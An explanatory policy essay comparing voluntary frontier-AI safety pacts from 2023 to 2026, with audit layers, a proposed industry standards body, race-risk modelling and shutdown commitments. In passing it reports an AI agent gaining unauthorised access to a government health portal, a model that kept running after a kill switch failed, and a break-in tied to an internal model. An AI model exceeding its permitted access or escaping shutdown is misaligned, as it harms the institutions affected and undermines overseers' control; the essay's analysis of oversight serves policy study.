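In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, and nine other companies later joined them. They promised to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to publish reports on what new models could do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. This was a disclosure pact and did not oblige any company to stop because of a test result. The companies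 meant the promises to last until laws on the same subjects replaced them.

Researchers led by Jennifer Wang graded all 16 companies in 2025 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. Still, rivals in an agreement get little assurance from a promise that nobody can confirm.

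The Frontier Model Forum did not announce its information-sharing agreement until March 2025, 20 months after the promise to share information.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level of severe risk that it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is an evaluation gate, but every company sets its own threshold and judges its own results.

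By 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published frameworks, the same 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, which makes the leading open-weight model, was one of the eight that had not. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished it about three months later than it had said it would. The published frameworks did little to define a gate, since all 12 companies scored poorly on stating how much risk they would accept.

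The Seoul commitments also gave nobody the authority to settle disputes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating them because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. That seems hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but companies set their own limits under the commitments, so they can change those limits and still claim to comply. The deadline for publishing frameworks was more useful because outsiders could check which companies had met it.

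### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Only the first step has led to firm promises.

Under that proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Critics pointed out that the terms OpenAI agreed with its evaluators in November were narrower. OpenAI also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which removes one source of pressure to release models quickly.

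Amodei wanted the companies to have "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", set with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Such limits would be a common rule in Gan's sense, but no company has committed to one.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War caps on missiles and argued that going "only somewhat fast" instead of "extremely fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

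This is plausible if both sides keep to the limit. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and both halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 14 months to reach the current American level. If China secretly kept its old speed, it would still need only seven months, during which the United States would advance half as far as it would have at full speed. The strategic disadvantage of slowing down therefore depends mainly on verification.

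Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call. Musk also proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would resemble the joint nuclear tests of 1988. Neither ABC News nor Fladgate mentions a promise from Musk or Hassabis to admit embedded evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that coordination was necessary, arguing that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh's model and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* both include such an incentive, but in Gan's baseline the prize for arriving early offsets much of it.

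Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Nvidia's chips run most of the world's AI systems, so the company profits from the race whoever wins. About two weeks later, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. The accord is unlikely to require a slowdown, because the leaders of both companies had just rejected calls for one.

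### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended.
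2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

Large American companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, and no law backs it.

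The companies say they are "committed to doing this", and add that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported at the time. The text contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. None of the four layers, as Gan describes them, includes a test result at which work must stop.

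Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because audits don't change how much each lab gains by speeding up. In the model, the probability of catastrophe therefore stays at 75% unless the audits lead to more safety work.

To find out how much more safety work could achieve, Gan imposes a higher safety share on every lab and lets the labs choose their own speed again.

| Computing power each lab spends on safety | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
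|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety spending, from 5% to 25%, lowers the risk only from 75.0% to 53.6%, for two reasons. First, safety research has diminishing returns, so with five times the computing power, labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast. By the paper's formulas, that would reduce the risk to about 46% if the labs kept their old speed. Second, safer models make each month of delay less valuable, so the labs speed up. This shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 16, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

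The last row also shows a weakness of the model. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left to serve customers. Labs in the model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less, and the result would be closer to 46% than Gan's figure suggests. But the Accord does not require a safety share of 25% or any other amount, so the actual effect of its audits could be much smaller.

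Even the more favourable figure falls well short of what a common rule can achieve. A rule that allows only a year's delay reduces the risk about as much, to 47%, with no increase in safety spending.

#### The Accord as a first step

There is still a reasonable case for the Accord as a beginning. A fall in risk from 75.0% to 53.6% is slightly larger than a single lab achieves in Gan's model by almost ending its own capability research, which reduces the risk to 57%. The Accord also commits Meta and xAI to outside auditors, although neither has matched the access pledges of Anthropic and OpenAI. A gate needs auditors who already know a company's systems, and finding and training them after a crisis had begun would take time.

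Audits might also give each company confidence that its rivals are behaving well. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model such confidence can sustain joint pacing. For the Accord's audits to do the same, the companies would first have to agree on a pace, and the auditors would have to tell each company something about what they found at its rivals.

The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to coordinate further, though an agreement on pace would raise the antitrust problems described earlier. They could start by adding a modest requirement that every auditor use the same dangerous-capability tests and tell the other signers when a model crosses a threshold.

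The case depends on later steps that nobody has promised to take. The signers of the 2023 commitments also expected legislation to follow, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. A voluntary audit scheme could even make such a law seem less urgent.

Separately, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the federal government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials could use this access to repeat a company's tests. But access tied to a release date does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

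### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the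 report.

The fullest list of SAFA's intended tasks is in an account of that reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors
- set the standards that decide which models need evaluation.

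These tasks would fix several faults in the older pacts. Companies that signed in Seoul each chose their own limits, and a shared body could write one set for all of them. Common rules for incidents would make companies' reports comparable. But the reported tasks do not include ordering a pause, and Stan found that the planners had not set out enforcement powers. The planners were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, because CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing.

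The companies modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong. Without a similar law for AI developers, a developer that SAFA expelled could go on training and selling models as before.

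Google, Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Until then, any restraint SAFA might encourage would not cover them. The arrangement also adds to the fear of a safety cartel, since three leading companies would help decide when a competitor's model needs testing.

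The choice of staff could create conflicts of interest too. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, as a scientific adviser, though it may not have approached everyone on its list. METR already evaluates all three companies and would be an obvious candidate to become a certified auditor. If Barnes joined, she would need to stay out of decisions about METR. A designer could similarly reduce the companies' influence by giving them no vote on which auditors qualify.

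### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, most of them by video. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the signers of the resulting declaration as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four non-profits and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

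Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signers to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, holding everyone in the industry responsible for their part, and sharing information and early warnings. It lists the Seoul commitments among the foundations for this work and calls progress on incident reporting and verification urgent.

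Companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks and to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If companies used the same tests, the directory would let rivals and governments compare models directly, which they cannot do with today's system cards.

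The Paris Call has the broadest disclosure terms of any pact in the table, but Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. An "early" warning could therefore mean one day or three months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signers also set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, argues the declaration lacks enforcement power.

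The companies also promised to be able to shut their models down. Unlike an evaluation gate, a shutdown mechanism stops a model that is already misbehaving but does not prevent the company from training a more dangerous one. Fladgate reported that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed during an incident, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A stronger pact would require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms regularly in front of an outside evaluator.

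The absence of the United States and China limits the Paris Call more than any weakness in its wording. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but his government did not sign. Britain and Japan also took part but were not among the six countries that signed, though others can still join. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to take up AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that countries might choose different ways to monitor models.

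Australia chose legislation instead. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal. The public learned of it only on 23 September, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, whose government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November, one day after OpenAI signed the Paris Call, the government announced plans for mandatory rules, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" if they did not. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the models the rules would cover.
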